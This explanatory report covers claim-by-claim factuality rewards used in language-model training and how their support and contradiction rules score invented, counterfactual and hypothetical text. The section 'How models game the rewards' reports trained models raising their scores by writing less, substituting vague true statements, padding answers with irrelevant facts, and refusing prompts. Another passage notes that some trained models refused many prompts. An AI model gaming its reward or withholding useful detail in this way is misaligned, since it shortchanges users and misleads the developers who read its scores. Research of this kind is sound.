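# Claim-by-claim factuality rewards and fiction: how they treat invented and counterfactual text

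## What are these rewards, and why does fiction raise a problem for them?

A claim-by-claim factuality reward is a score that developers use to train a language model to make fewer false statements. A program splits each of the model's answers into short statements, checks each one against search results or the model's own confidence, and turns the verdicts into the score. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers built the method for biographies and factual questions, where a sentence that no source supports is probably an error. But users also ask the same models for short stories, alternate histories and answers to questions that begin "suppose that", all of which call for sentences that are not true.

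### Rewards, preference tuning and online reinforcement learning

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This objective does not enforce factual correctness, as Chen, Asai and colleagues point out in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), so developers try to add it in post-training. A reward at this stage is a number assigned to a response to a given prompt, and a higher number means the response is better by the developer's chosen standard. The training algorithm uses these numbers to make some responses more likely and others less likely.

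Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used form of preference tuning, trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. The developer collects the pairs once, before training starts, and marks the better response in each. Training then makes the better response more probable relative to the other. For a DPO baseline, Chen and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt, computed the share of correct claims in each response, and paired the two whose shares differed most. They kept the lengths of the two within 10% of each other, because otherwise the model might learn to favor a particular length.

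In online reinforcement learning, the current model answers a prompt, a program scores the answer, and the algorithm adjusts the model, which then produces the next answers. Chen and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to one prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the algorithm makes the first more likely and the other three less likely. Training also applies a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model. It therefore maximizes the average of r − β·KL, where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty protects abilities that the reward does not measure, to a degree that depends on β.

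Online training makes any behavior that raises the score more frequent, whether or not the developer intended it. A flaw in the scoring rule therefore does more harm in training than in a test that only measures a finished model. These rewards can work well on the task they are designed for. Chen and colleagues cut a Qwen3 model's hallucination rate in open-ended factual writing by 39.3%, using a reward of 1 for responses that no retrieved document contradicted and 0 for the rest.

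### Two senses of hallucination

Researchers use "hallucination" for two different faults. In an intrinsic hallucination, the model departs from a text it was given, as when it summarizes a contract and gets the signing date wrong. They call sticking to the given text faithfulness. An extrinsic hallucination is an error about the world, such as giving the wrong birth year for a singer when no document was supplied. Factuality rewards target the extrinsic kind.

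Chen and colleagues define that kind in two slightly different ways: as plausible but factually incorrect information in their introduction, and as output that "cannot be verified from the training data" in their survey of earlier work. The difference hardly matters for the singer's birth year, but it matters a lot for fiction, because a sentence about a woman the writer invented isn't wrong about any real person, but nobody can verify it.

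### One sentence from a biography, one from a short story

The claim-by-claim approach to scoring long answers goes back to *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which introduced it as a measurement. Others later turned such measurements into rewards. Judging whole sentences was too coarse, because a ChatGPT sentence held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. *FACTSCORE* therefore broke each response into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and computed the share supported by a source that users would trust, in this case Wikipedia. The score measured whether that source supported a claim, not whether the claim was true in general.

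One of the biographies they collected, written by the search-based system PerplexityAI, contained the sentence "On November 25th, 2023, Glover Teixeira became an American citizen." The sentence splits easily into the claim that Teixeira, a mixed martial arts fighter, became an American citizen and the claim that this happened on that date. Wikipedia supports the first claim but gives the date as November 2020, so checking the claims separately shows that the error is in the date.

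Min and colleagues chose biographies because they are specific and objective and because Wikipedia covers people reasonably well. The coverage matters because it lets a missing mention count as evidence against a claim. For example, another PerplexityAI biography listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the films of the actress Julia Faye. Wikipedia's page on Faye did not mention the film, and its page on the film did not mention Faye. Min and colleagues counted the claim as an error, reasoning that Wikipedia would have mentioned the fact if it were true.

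Suppose a user asks for a short story and the model writes, "The night the ferry stopped running, Osgood Pell buried his brother's violin behind the church." This sentence also splits easily into claims: Osgood Pell had a brother, the brother owned a violin, Pell buried it, and he did so behind a church. A verifier, the system that labels claims as acceptable or not, can look up each claim and will find nothing. Here the lack of evidence is no sign of poor quality, because the model invented Pell for the story. The procedure still runs normally and gives the story a low score, just as it would a careless biography.

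How low the score is depends on the rule. A support rule, such as the one in *FACTSCORE*, passes a claim only if evidence supports it, so every claim about Pell fails. A contradiction rule, such as the one Chen and colleagues used, passes a response unless evidence conflicts with it, so a story that gives Pell a violin can pass. These verdicts follow from the rules as written, but how an actual verifier treats a story has to be measured.

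Pell is an invented entity, meaning a person, place or thing made up for the text, with no outside evidence about it. Two other kinds of text also cause problems.

- An alternate history deliberately changes known facts about real people or events. "In January 1961 Richard Nixon took the oath of office as president" belongs in a story about a different 1960 election. Here the sources are far from silent. They name Kennedy, so the sentence fails under both rules.
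- A stipulated premise is a false or unproven assumption that the user asks the model to reason or write from. Asked what would happen to the tides if the Moon had twice its mass, a model may answer that lunar tides would be about twice as high. That is roughly right as a conditional. If the splitting step drops the "if", what remains is a false statement about the tides on Earth.

The two senses of hallucination seldom conflict in ordinary factual work, because a user who supplies a document generally wants answers that are true both to the document and to the world. They do conflict in alternate histories and when the user stipulates a false premise. To follow a prompt about President Nixon's 1961 inauguration, the model has to contradict the historical record, and a response that corrects the premise ignores the request. Stories about invented people can also be unfaithful to the prompt.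 If the user specified that Pell was left-handed, a right-handed Pell is a mistake, but one that can't be found with a search engine.

### Assertion and pretence

In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, the philosopher John Searle (1975) gives an account of why a novelist's false sentences are not errors. He compares a *New York Times* report by Eileen Shanahan with the opening of a novel by Iris Murdoch, in which a lieutenant named Andrew Chase-White potters about a garden near Dublin in April 1916. Shanahan makes assertions, and under Searle's rules, someone who asserts something commits herself to its truth and to believing it, must be able to give evidence or reasons for it, and must not be saying something already obvious to both speaker and hearer. Readers can hold Shanahan to these rules but not Murdoch, even though Murdoch's words have their usual meanings and her sentences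 have the same grammar as Shanahan's.

On Searle's account, Murdoch pretends to make assertions when she writes fiction. Searle distinguishes pretending in order to deceive, as when someone pretends to be Nixon to get past the Secret Service, from pretending without deceit, as in a game of charades. He places fiction in the second group. Shared conventions suspend the usual link between an utterance and the speaker's commitment to its truth, and a reader who did not know these conventions would mistake fiction for lying.

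A verifier with a support rule is in roughly that reader's position. It tests whether claims are true and whether evidence backs them. Those are two of the obligations that come with assertion, and the author of a fictional sentence never took them on. The verifier may also have no way to tell that a sentence is fiction. Searle argued that the author's intention makes a text fiction, and that no property of its syntax or meaning does. "Osgood Pell had a brother" could appear in an obituary. His argument is about what fiction is, so it still allows good guesses from cues such as "Once upon a time". But guessing requires the surrounding story or the user's request, and splitting a response into atomic claims tends to remove both.

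It would be too quick to conclude that a checker should simply leave stories alone. Searle observed that most fiction contains real references, and he proposed a test for sorting them out: ask what would count as a mistake. If Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson travel from Baker Street to Paddington Station by a geographically impossible route, Conan Doyle has blundered. If no Dr Watson ever lived, he has not. The standard moves with the genre, since a journey to a distant planet in a microsecond suits science fiction and would wreck a Holmes story. Some sentences in a novel are even plain assertions, and Searle counts Tolstoy's remark about happy and unhappy families at the start of *Anna Karenina* among them. So a single page of fiction can hold sentences that deserve a fact-check next to sentences for which the idea makes no sense. (Whether a sentence is true *within* its story is a separate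 matter again.)

García-Carpintero, following Gregory Currie, rejects the analysis in terms of pretence and holds that making fiction is a speech act in its own right, an invitation to imagine something. The dispute changes little for a verifier because, under both views, Murdoch has not told anyone that Chase-White existed.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Two large developers have written a distinction of this kind into their published norms. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models and states that it plays a crucial role in training. Its honesty norms apply to sincere assertions, meaning genuine first-person claims that something is true, but not to performative assertions, which both parties know are not a direct expression of the speaker's own views. Claude can therefore write a persuasive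 essay on request, play a role, or tell a lie the user has asked for without breaking these norms. It may answer within a framework that is clear from context, for example by explaining what a tarot card means without first discussing whether tarot predicts anything. Anthropic also counts refusing to engage with clearly hypothetical scenarios, fiction or thought experiments as a fault.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behavior. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant not to mislead anyone with intentionally untrue statements, a default that only explicit instructions can override. Its examples of instructions to fabricate facts include a request for made-up government statistics for a satirical news article. Under a separate rule, the assistant should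 help with role-play and creative work without imposing an objective point of view.

Anthropic's exemption depends on what both parties understand, which can be clear from context alone. The exemption in OpenAI's honesty rule depends on an explicit instruction, although a story the user requested misleads nobody and arguably doesn't fall under the rule. The difference could matter when fiction is only implied, for example when a user starts describing events in an imaginary country without saying that they are made up.

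OpenAI has revised the Spec since the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced principles for users under 18 that December, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a further revision on 18 August 2026 that clarifies how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises". Stipulated premises are a closely related subject, so the earlier wording may not reflect OpenAI's current position on them.

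### Two questions to keep apart

Norms like these describe what a developer intends. A reward that scores the sentences about Osgood Pell as false would work against those norms if it were applied to stories and had any effect. Both conditions are very uncertain, and each needs different evidence.

Researchers can check whether the verifier marks fiction as false by giving it stories and counting its verdicts, which requires no training. To find out whether training with that verifier changes how the model writes fiction, they need to compare stories from before and after training, ideally with a second model that went through the same training under a different reward.

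Even if the verifier marks invented sentences as unsupported, training may not change how the model writes fiction. The training prompts may include no requests for stories, in which case the verifier never scores any. Even if they do include some, GRPO compares each story's score with the group average, so when every sampled story scores 0, the reward doesn't favour any of them. When the scores differ, the story with fewer unsupported sentences gets the higher reward, and the model could learn to write fiction with fewer invented particulars, or fiction that stays closer to the record. This follows from the scoring rule, but experiments are needed to show whether the effect is noticeable against the pull of the KL penalty.

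Even if the answer to the first question is no, the second remains open. The same model weights produce both the biographies and the stories, so a habit learned on factual prompts, such as caution about names and dates, might carry over into fiction that no verifier ever scored. This report calls such a change spillover. Chen and colleagues found that some factuality rewards lowered the quality of general instruction following, so these rewards can have side effects beyond the checked claims, but on this evidence it is a conjecture that those effects extend to fiction.

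## How is a response turned into claims, verdicts and a training signal?

A language model extracts claims from a response, a search system collects evidence, and another model gives each claim a verdict. A formula combines the verdicts into a score, which a training algorithm uses to adjust the model that wrote the response. The steps that produce the score come from two evaluation tools, *FACTSCORE* (2023) and SAFE (2024).

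### Extracting claims

To build *FACTSCORE*, Min and colleagues had three systems write biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each biography into a draft list of atomic claims, which human annotators corrected. Other annotators then used English Wikipedia to label each claim supported, not supported or irrelevant to the prompt. Two annotators labeling the same biographies agreed on 88% to 96% of labels, depending on the system that wrote them. Annotation cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automated version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and has a language model decide whether they support each claim. It estimated the score from human annotation with an error below 2%.

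This extraction method leaves pronouns in place. From a biography of Lanny Flaherty it produced the claim "His notable film credits include The Game", which nobody can check without knowing who "his" refers to. SAFE, from Wei and colleagues' *Long-form Factuality in Large Language Models* (2024), was designed for a wider range of subjects. It keeps *FACTSCORE*'s extraction prompt almost unchanged, but adds a step that replaces vague references with names, followed by a relevance check to determine whether each claim is worth verifying.

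That account of SAFE comes from Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), who criticize it in the paper on their competing method, *VERISCORE*. They report that SAFE's relevance check threw out verifiable claims, and that revising and checking 100 claims one after another with GPT-4 took 35 minutes. SAFE also splits text too finely. From a passage about Longwood House, it extracted four claims: that the house is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. As a result, much the same information counts several times in the score.

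Song and colleagues' tool, VeriScore, tries to extract only verifiable claims and is supposed to pass over fiction, which a later section examines. It reads each sentence together with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns as it extracts claims. Annotators preferred its claim lists to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments. The comparison somewhat favored VeriScore, though, because the annotators were looking for lists with little unverifiable content, and Song and colleagues had left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money. Other researchers later used VeriScore as a training reward.

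### Evidence and verdicts

*FACTSCORE* retrieves evidence from Wikipedia, while SAFE and VeriScore use Google Search. VeriScore uses the claim itself as the query and keeps the title, snippet and link of up to ten results, so its verifier receives only a few lines from each page.

Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against such search results. The claims came from model responses to a range of prompts, most of them factual:

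- For 176 claims (55%), the results supported every part of the claim.
- For 9 claims (2.8%), the results contradicted some part of it.
- For 128 claims (40%), the results neither supported nor contradicted at least one part.
- For 7 claims (2.2%), different results pointed in different directions.

Because contradictions were rare, VeriScore merges the last three groups into a single "unsupported" label, which makes it a support rule. Of the 144 claims that would fail under this rule, 128 would fail because the search results were inconclusive about some part of the claim, and only 9 because the results contradicted it.

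Many of these failures involve ordinary statements that are hard to look up. One response stated that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. The claim failed because no snippet mentioned both the era and the stuffed tigers, and Song and colleagues found nothing for or against it in their own extensive search. They concede that the system makes it hard to tell whether an unsupported claim is a hallucination. So even on factual prompts, a support rule mostly detects missing evidence, and a model trained on it learns to avoid both false statements and statements that search snippets don't cover.

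### From verdicts to a score

*FACTSCORE* uses the simplest possible formula. If C is the set of claims in a response y, and |C| is their number, then

f(y) = (1/|C|) · Σ 1[the source supports c],

where the sum runs over every claim c in C and the bracket equals 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if not. The score of a model is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. Prompts where the model abstains drop out of the average. The formula gives every claim the same weight and assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports it. In the human evaluation, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. The published label counts imply that irrelevant claims stayed in the denominator, so they lowered the score as much as unsupported ones.

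This score is factual precision and takes no account of how much the response covers. A response with a single correct claim scores 100%. SAFE therefore introduced F1@K, which also measures recall up to a target of K claims. With S as the number of supported claims,

P = S/|C|, R = min(S/K, 1), F1@K = 2PR/(P + R),

and the score is 0 when S = 0. Recall usually means the share of all relevant facts that a response includes, but nobody can list all the relevant facts about a person, so K stands in for that total. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that models produced for each type of prompt, which gave 26 for biographies and 11 for a collection of general chatbot requests.

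Suppose a model answers a question about Marie Curie like this: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1911, and she died in Paris in 1934." The extractor finds six claims: the birthplace, the birth year, the two prizes, the place of death and the year of death. Five are correct, but the claim about Paris is false because Curie died in a sanatorium in the French Alps. Precision is 5/6, or 0.83. If K is 10, recall is 5/10, and F1@10, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.625.

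If a second answer makes fifteen claims and ten are correct, precision drops to 0.67, but recall reaches 1 and F1@10 rises to 0.80. The second answer therefore scores higher than the first, even though it contains five errors rather than one.

As long as S is below K, F1@K simplifies to 2S/(|C| + K). Adding one more claim then raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being supported is greater than S/(|C| + K), which is half the current score. For the first Curie answer that threshold is 5/16, so adding a claim with a one-in-three chance of being supported raises the expected score. Under precision alone, the same claim would need a better than five-in-six chance. Training on precision therefore encourages a model to leave out doubtful claims, while training on F1@K encourages it to keep adding claims until S reaches K. Song and colleagues noticed this second tendency in their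 measurements and called it debatable whether longer responses should always score higher.

### Training on pairs of responses

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues turned *FACTSCORE* into a training signal with DPO in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). For each prompt, they sampled several responses from a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 extracted the claims, and a smaller model judged each one against Wikipedia. They formed every pair of responses to the same prompt, marked the one with the higher precision as better, and dropped ties. Ten biographies of one person give 45 pairs, so 296 training subjects gave up to 13,320 pairs without any human labeling. They also tried a version that replaced Wikipedia with a model's own confidence, which a later section covers.

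For a better response y_w and a worse response y_l, DPO minimizes

−log σ( β·log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β·log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] ),

where π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under the original model, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the better response relative to that of the worse one. Here β controls how far the model may drift from the original. The loss contains only the order of the two responses, so a precision of 0.90 against 0.88 counts exactly as much as 0.90 against 0.20.

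In Llama-1's biographies, wrong claims per response fell from 12.2 to 3.8, while correct claims rose slightly, from 13.8 to 14.8. Tian and colleagues report cutting the claim error rate by more than 50% for biographies and 20–30% for medical questions, though their table shows a larger gain for Llama-2 on medical questions, from 36.5% wrong to 21.7%, a cut of about 40%. Human raters who checked a sample of the Llama-1 responses put the accuracy of biographies at 58% before training and 85% after, so the improvement wasn't just an artifact of the automated score.

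### Online training: the advantage and the KL penalty

GRPO, the online method introduced in the previous section, gives each response an advantage, a number that shows how it compares with the others in its group. For n responses to a prompt with rewards r₁ to rₙ, the standard formula is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ),

where std is the standard deviation. If four responses score 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the advantages are 1.73 for the first response and −0.58 for each of the others. If the scores are 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Dividing by the standard deviation turns a difference of a tenth of a point into a push nearly as strong as the one between complete success and complete failure. With a continuous score such as precision, one wrong verdict from the verifier can therefore decide which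 response the training favors.

The algorithm then adjusts the probability of each token, meaning each word or piece of a word. With ρ as the token's new probability divided by its old one, it maximizes the average of

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·KL.

The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which removes the incentive to make a very large change in one update. Tong Chen and colleagues, whose contradiction rule the previous section described, calculate the KL term as

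KL = π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1.

This term is 0 when the trained model and the original give a text the same probability, and positive otherwise. It is 0.19 if training doubles the probability and 0.31 if training halves it. The term is multiplied by β, which was between 0.001 and 0.003 in the experiments.

### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

The first of the online rewards comes from a group at Meta led by Xilun Chen, who is not the Chen of the previous paragraph. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a paper first released in August 2025, built a faster version of VeriScore because the original took about two minutes per response. Theirs took less than five seconds. Their reward for a response is

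S/(|C| + 1) + λ·log(1 + S) + μ·w,

or −1 if the response breaks the required format. The first term is precision with a 1 added to the denominator, and the second rewards detail. In the third, w is 1 if a language model prefers the response to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. This last term is there to keep answers relevant and useful.

They describe the added 1 as a way to avoid dividing by zero, but it also creates a small reward for length. A response whose only claim is correct gets 1/2 from the first term, while a response with fifty claims, all correct, gets 50/51. This reward may help explain why supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 per response even when they trained on the first term alone.

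For their main model, they set μ to 0.1 and λ to 0, which removed the detail term from the formula. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, taught it to reason before answering, and then ran GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, using about 4,000 synthetic fact-seeking prompts with four responses each. Averaged over six benchmarks, precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and supported claims rose from 23.5 to 29.0 per response. GPT-4o, used as a judge, preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 54.4% of the time.

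A DPO version reached almost the same precision, 67.8%, but the judge preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time. Xilun Chen and colleagues credit both online training and the fuller reward for the difference. In their ablations, GRPO on the first term alone had a win rate of 43.5%, which suggests that about two-thirds of the gap between DPO and the main model came from adding the relevance term. They did not have people check any of the results, and they acknowledge that training against one verification system could tune a model to that system's quirks. To reduce this risk, they used different models for training and evaluation.

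### All claims or nothing

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, kept the support rule but gave no partial credit. Their reward for long answers is

f_claim − 0.2·p_format − 0.2·p_density.

The first term is 1 if reference documents support every claim and 0 if any claim fails. The format penalty applies to garbled or repetitive text. The density penalty is 0 for a rich answer, 0.5 for an answer with some extra information and 1 for one that only answers the question. A language model judge assigns all three values after checking the answer against the documents, which the model being trained sees only for some prompts. The published judge prompt works sentence by sentence rather than claim by claim. It instructs the judge to be extremely strict and to count a sentence as unsupported unless a clear excerpt in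 the documents supports it.

Under this rule, the Curie answer gets no reward for its five correct claims. An answer without errors scores 1 if it is rich and 0.8 if it is minimal. If the minimal answer is certain to be correct, writing the rich one therefore raises the expected reward only if the chance of getting everything right is above 80%. For an answer with fourteen independent claims, each claim would have to be more than 98% likely to pass.

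The results fit this arithmetic. Under Wang and colleagues' preferred version of training, the share of Qwen3-4B's responses with no failed claims rose from 38% to 73% on LongFact, a set of questions on many topics, while the average number of claims fell from 22.6 to 14.7. On biography prompts from *FACTSCORE*, the share rose from 5% to 44%, and the number of claims fell from 16.6 to 8.0. Much of the gain on biographies may come from refusals, because the trained Qwen3-4B models refused about 30% of these prompts and the evaluation counted a refusal as a response without errors.

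### Binary RAR checks the whole response

Tong Chen and colleagues' binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) skips claim extraction and applies the contradiction rule to the whole response. A verifier reads the prompt, the response and some retrieved text, then gives a single verdict of 1 or 0. The Curie answer would score 0 if the retrieved text included where she died, and "I don't know" would score 1.

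They collected the evidence before training. For each prompt, they ran a Google search based on a reference response, saved up to ten web pages, and discarded the prompt if they found fewer than three. During training, a keyword-based search picked the eight most relevant passages from those pages, and the verifier, Qwen3-32B, read them along with the response in a single pass. This was two to four times as fast as VeriScore. Because the pages were saved in advance, the verifier can catch an error only if they cover the point, and a model that strays from what the reference response discussed is less likely to be contradicted.

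They compared training methods on biographies and on WildHallucination, a benchmark of other long factual answers. The table gives hallucination rates for Qwen3-8B, the percentage of atomic claims that evidence did not support.

| Training | Biographies | WildHallucination | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 76.2 | 47.6 | 61.9 |
| DPO on VeriScore precision | 66.9 | 39.8 | 53.4 |
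| RL with a general quality judge | 80.4 | 50.3 | 65.4 |
| RL with VeriScore | 51.7 | 29.5 | 40.6 |
| RL with Binary RAR | 45.8 | 29.2 | 37.5 |

Binary RAR came out ahead even though it was trained with a contradiction rule and tested with a support rule. On this model, its lead over VeriScore comes almost entirely from biographies. On the smaller Qwen3-4B the lead was wider, with averages of 37.7 and 46.9. Training with the quality judge, which rewards a general notion of a good answer, made the model less accurate.

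After Binary RAR training, the average biography contained 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the lost claims were unsupported.

Tong Chen and colleagues tested whether the all-or-nothing score or the check of the whole response was responsible for this. Answer quality still declined when they turned VeriScore into a binary reward with a cutoff at 0.5, and when they rewarded the share of claims that evidence didn't contradict. A third variant kept the whole-response check but replaced the binary verdict with a rating from 0 to 10, and the model learned to write in a style that the verifier rated highly. They conclude that both features are necessary. The case for a binary score is weaker than the table alone suggests, though, because Wang and colleagues compared it with the share of supported claims in their own setup and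 found little difference, with marginally better claim-level accuracy when they rewarded the share.

### A 2026 method that labels the reasoning

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) run VeriScore on each step of the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and label the step reliable if the share of supported claims is above a threshold. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer so that it relies only on the reliable steps, and the model learns to imitate the labeled reasoning and the revised answer. In a check of 1,000 answers, rewriting raised factuality from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the rewritten answers added nothing that wasn't already in the original reasoning or answer. Smaller models go through a second stage, in which they write their own reasoning and answers and are trained to match the word probabilities of a larger trained model.

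Luo and colleagues also reran the two online rewards, and their results look very different from the table above. On Qwen3-8B, the original model had an F1@K score of 65.6, compared with 65.2 for the VeriScore reward and 65.8 for Binary RAR. Their own method scored 69.1, or 70.6 with the second stage. F1@K falls when a response has fewer than K supported claims, so a model that became more accurate by writing less might show no gain. The training prompts, benchmarks and evaluating model also differed from those used for the table. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same two rewards raised the score from 61.5 to about 68. The benefit seems to depend a lot on the model and the metric.

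### How models game the rewards

A model can raise its score without learning more facts, most easily by writing less. Min and colleagues found that precision declines over the course of a biography, probably because the best-known facts come first and early mistakes lead to later ones, so stopping early raises the score. Tong Chen and colleagues found that a model trained with a KL weight of 0.001 got the Binary RAR reward by giving brief, uninformative answers. Raising the weight to 0.003 prevented this, but the right weight seems to vary, since they used 0.001 for their reported Qwen3-8B model. Wang and colleagues removed the KL penalty and relied on the density penalty, and their models still became much terser. On short trivia questions, one of those models stopped giving wrong answers before it started giving more right ones.

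A model can also become less informative without writing shorter responses. Tong Chen and colleagues found that a model trained with VeriScore tended to replace informative details with broad, trivially true statements. Each of these counts as a supported claim, so precision rises even as the answer loses detail. Binary RAR does not count claims, so such statements cannot inflate a claim count, though a vague response is also hard to contradict.

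A model can also score well by making true statements that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, Xilun Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Precision and detail were both high. Adding the detail term to the reward without the relevance term makes this worse. In that version, precision rose to 74.5%, the highest of any version they tried, and supported claims rose to 38.3 per response, but the win rate against the original model fell to 36.9%. Judged only on precision and claim counts, this version would have looked clearly better than the main model.

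The countermeasures also have drawbacks. For DPO, Xilun Chen and colleagues also matched the lengths of the two responses in each pair and used only pairs whose precision differed by more than 0.1. This kept the answers detailed, but they still did poorly with the judge. Their relevance term worked better, but when they gave detail ten times its earlier weight, supported claims rose to 44.2 per response and the win rate fell below 50% again. Wang and colleagues tried rewarding a model for giving more informative answers than its earlier version. This barely increased the number of claims, possibly because the earlier answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred the shorter ones. When they then rewarded the number of claims directly, the model wrote more, but its accuracy was the lowest of the versions they compared.

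## What verdict does a search-based verifier give invented or counterfactual sentences?

Some pipelines include a step meant to remove fiction before checking starts, and a later section examines how well it works. If a story's sentences do reach the verifier, the verdict depends mostly on how the rule treats a lack of evidence and on whether the verifier is given the user's request.

### Three short texts scored by hand

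The verdicts in the following illustration come from applying the published rules to imagined search results, without using a search engine or model. The imagined results give the ordinary facts about Napoleon and the Moon and contain nothing about people or places the writer made up.

The first text comes from a story: "Wilmot Dace kept the lighthouse at Scarrow Haven for thirty-one years. He was born in the port, lost two fingers to a winch and taught the harbor master's daughter to read." It makes four claims, all about an invented man in an invented port.

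The second comes from an alternate history the user requested: "Napoleon won the Battle of Waterloo, near a town south of Brussels. Wellington died on the field, and Napoleon died in Paris in 1830." Waterloo is south of Brussels. The other three claims are false, since Napoleon lost, Wellington lived until 1852, and Napoleon died on Saint Helena in 1821.

In the third, a user writes, "Suppose Earth had a second moon with the same mass as ours but half as far away." The model answers: "It would circle Earth in about ten days and raise tides eight times as strong as the Moon's. The highest tides would come when both moons lined up with the Sun. The Moon's gravity is the main cause of the tides we have today." The last sentence is a fact, but the other three claims hold only under the supposition. This text has two rows in the table because a verifier can read those three claims either as statements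 about the real Earth or as conditionals.

| Text | Claims that pass the support rule | Claims that pass the contradiction rule | Single verdict on the whole response (contradiction rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse keeper | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Pass |
| Napoleon wins | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | Fail |
| Second moon, premise ignored | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | Fail |
| Second moon, premise honored | 1 of 4, or more if a page covers the same case | 4 of 4 | Pass |

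The first two texts would fail under a single verdict based on the support rule, like the one Wang and colleagues used. The third would also fail unless the search found pages that confirmed all of its conditionals.

The contradiction rule ranks the lighthouse story above the Napoleon text. The support rule reverses that order, but only because of the remark about Brussels. A model could therefore raise a story's score under the support rule by adding true statements the story doesn't need. For example, four accurate remarks about real coasts would lift the lighthouse story from 0% to 50%.

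If the reward is the share of claims that nothing contradicts, adding invented details can raise it. Adding eight details about made-up soldiers to the Napoleon text would raise its share from 1 in 4 to 9 in 12. The added details wouldn't change the single verdict on the whole response, because one sentence about Napoleon's victory is enough to fail it.

Stories about invented people like Dace would all score 0 under the support rule and all score 1 under the contradiction rule. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of equal scores, so the reward would affect the writing only through the real people, places and facts that some of the stories mention.

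### Why a lack of evidence counts as failure

*FACTSCORE* labels a claim "not supported" both when Wikipedia contradicts it and when Wikipedia has no evidence for it. Min and colleagues sorted 30 such claims from PerplexityAI's biographies. A single Wikipedia sentence contradicted 13 of them. Finding the error in another 7 required reading the whole page, often because the page lacked a mention, as with Julia Faye and *Cleopatra*. The remaining 10 included subjective statements and annotation mistakes.

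Contradictions were much rarer in the study of 320 claims behind VeriScore. Of the claims that Song and colleagues counted as unsupported, only about 1 in 9 had any evidence against it, counting those where search results conflicted. The rest failed for lack of evidence. The two samples aren't directly comparable, because Min and colleagues checked biographies against full Wikipedia pages, while Song and colleagues checked many kinds of claims against short search snippets. Claims about an invented character are more like those in the second sample, since no page about the character exists.

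A more thorough search would have settled few of the inconclusive cases. Song and colleagues looked further into 15 of them, chosen at random. Two claims were too vague to check, and the full web page behind a snippet confirmed one. For the other 12, extra searching found only one piece of evidence, a popular science article that weakly contradicted one claim.

One of the two vague claims was that archaeologists had unearthed Roman weapons near the Colosseum "on a sweltering summer afternoon". It reads like the start of a story, and some of the prompts behind the sample were for creative writing. All the annotators who saw the claim "Martha had passed away" also called it inconclusive. VeriScore's instructions require this verdict when a claim names a person or thing with no clear referent, and "Emily" is one of the examples. A claim about a character known only by a first name is therefore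 inconclusive, whatever the search finds.

A real setting does little to help claims about an invented character pass. VeriScore supports a claim only if the evidence supports every part of it and contradicts none. "Wilmot Dace moved to Glasgow in 1911" would fail even though Glasgow is real, because no evidence connects Dace to the city. The automated version of *FACTSCORE* could not process the lighthouse story as intended, because it takes its evidence from the Wikipedia page of the person named in the prompt.

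Some scoring functions fall between the two rules. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that deletes doubtful claims from an answer. One of its scorers accepts a claim only if at least one reference sentence supports it and none contradicts it, so a claim about Dace would fail. Another ignores neutral sentences and averages the scores of the rest. Every reference sentence would be neutral about Dace, so there would be nothing to average and the verdict would depend on the programmer's chosen default. The paper also points out that a standard metric treats an answer with no claims left as factual, so a story would count as factual if the filter deleted every claim in it.

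### What counts as a contradiction

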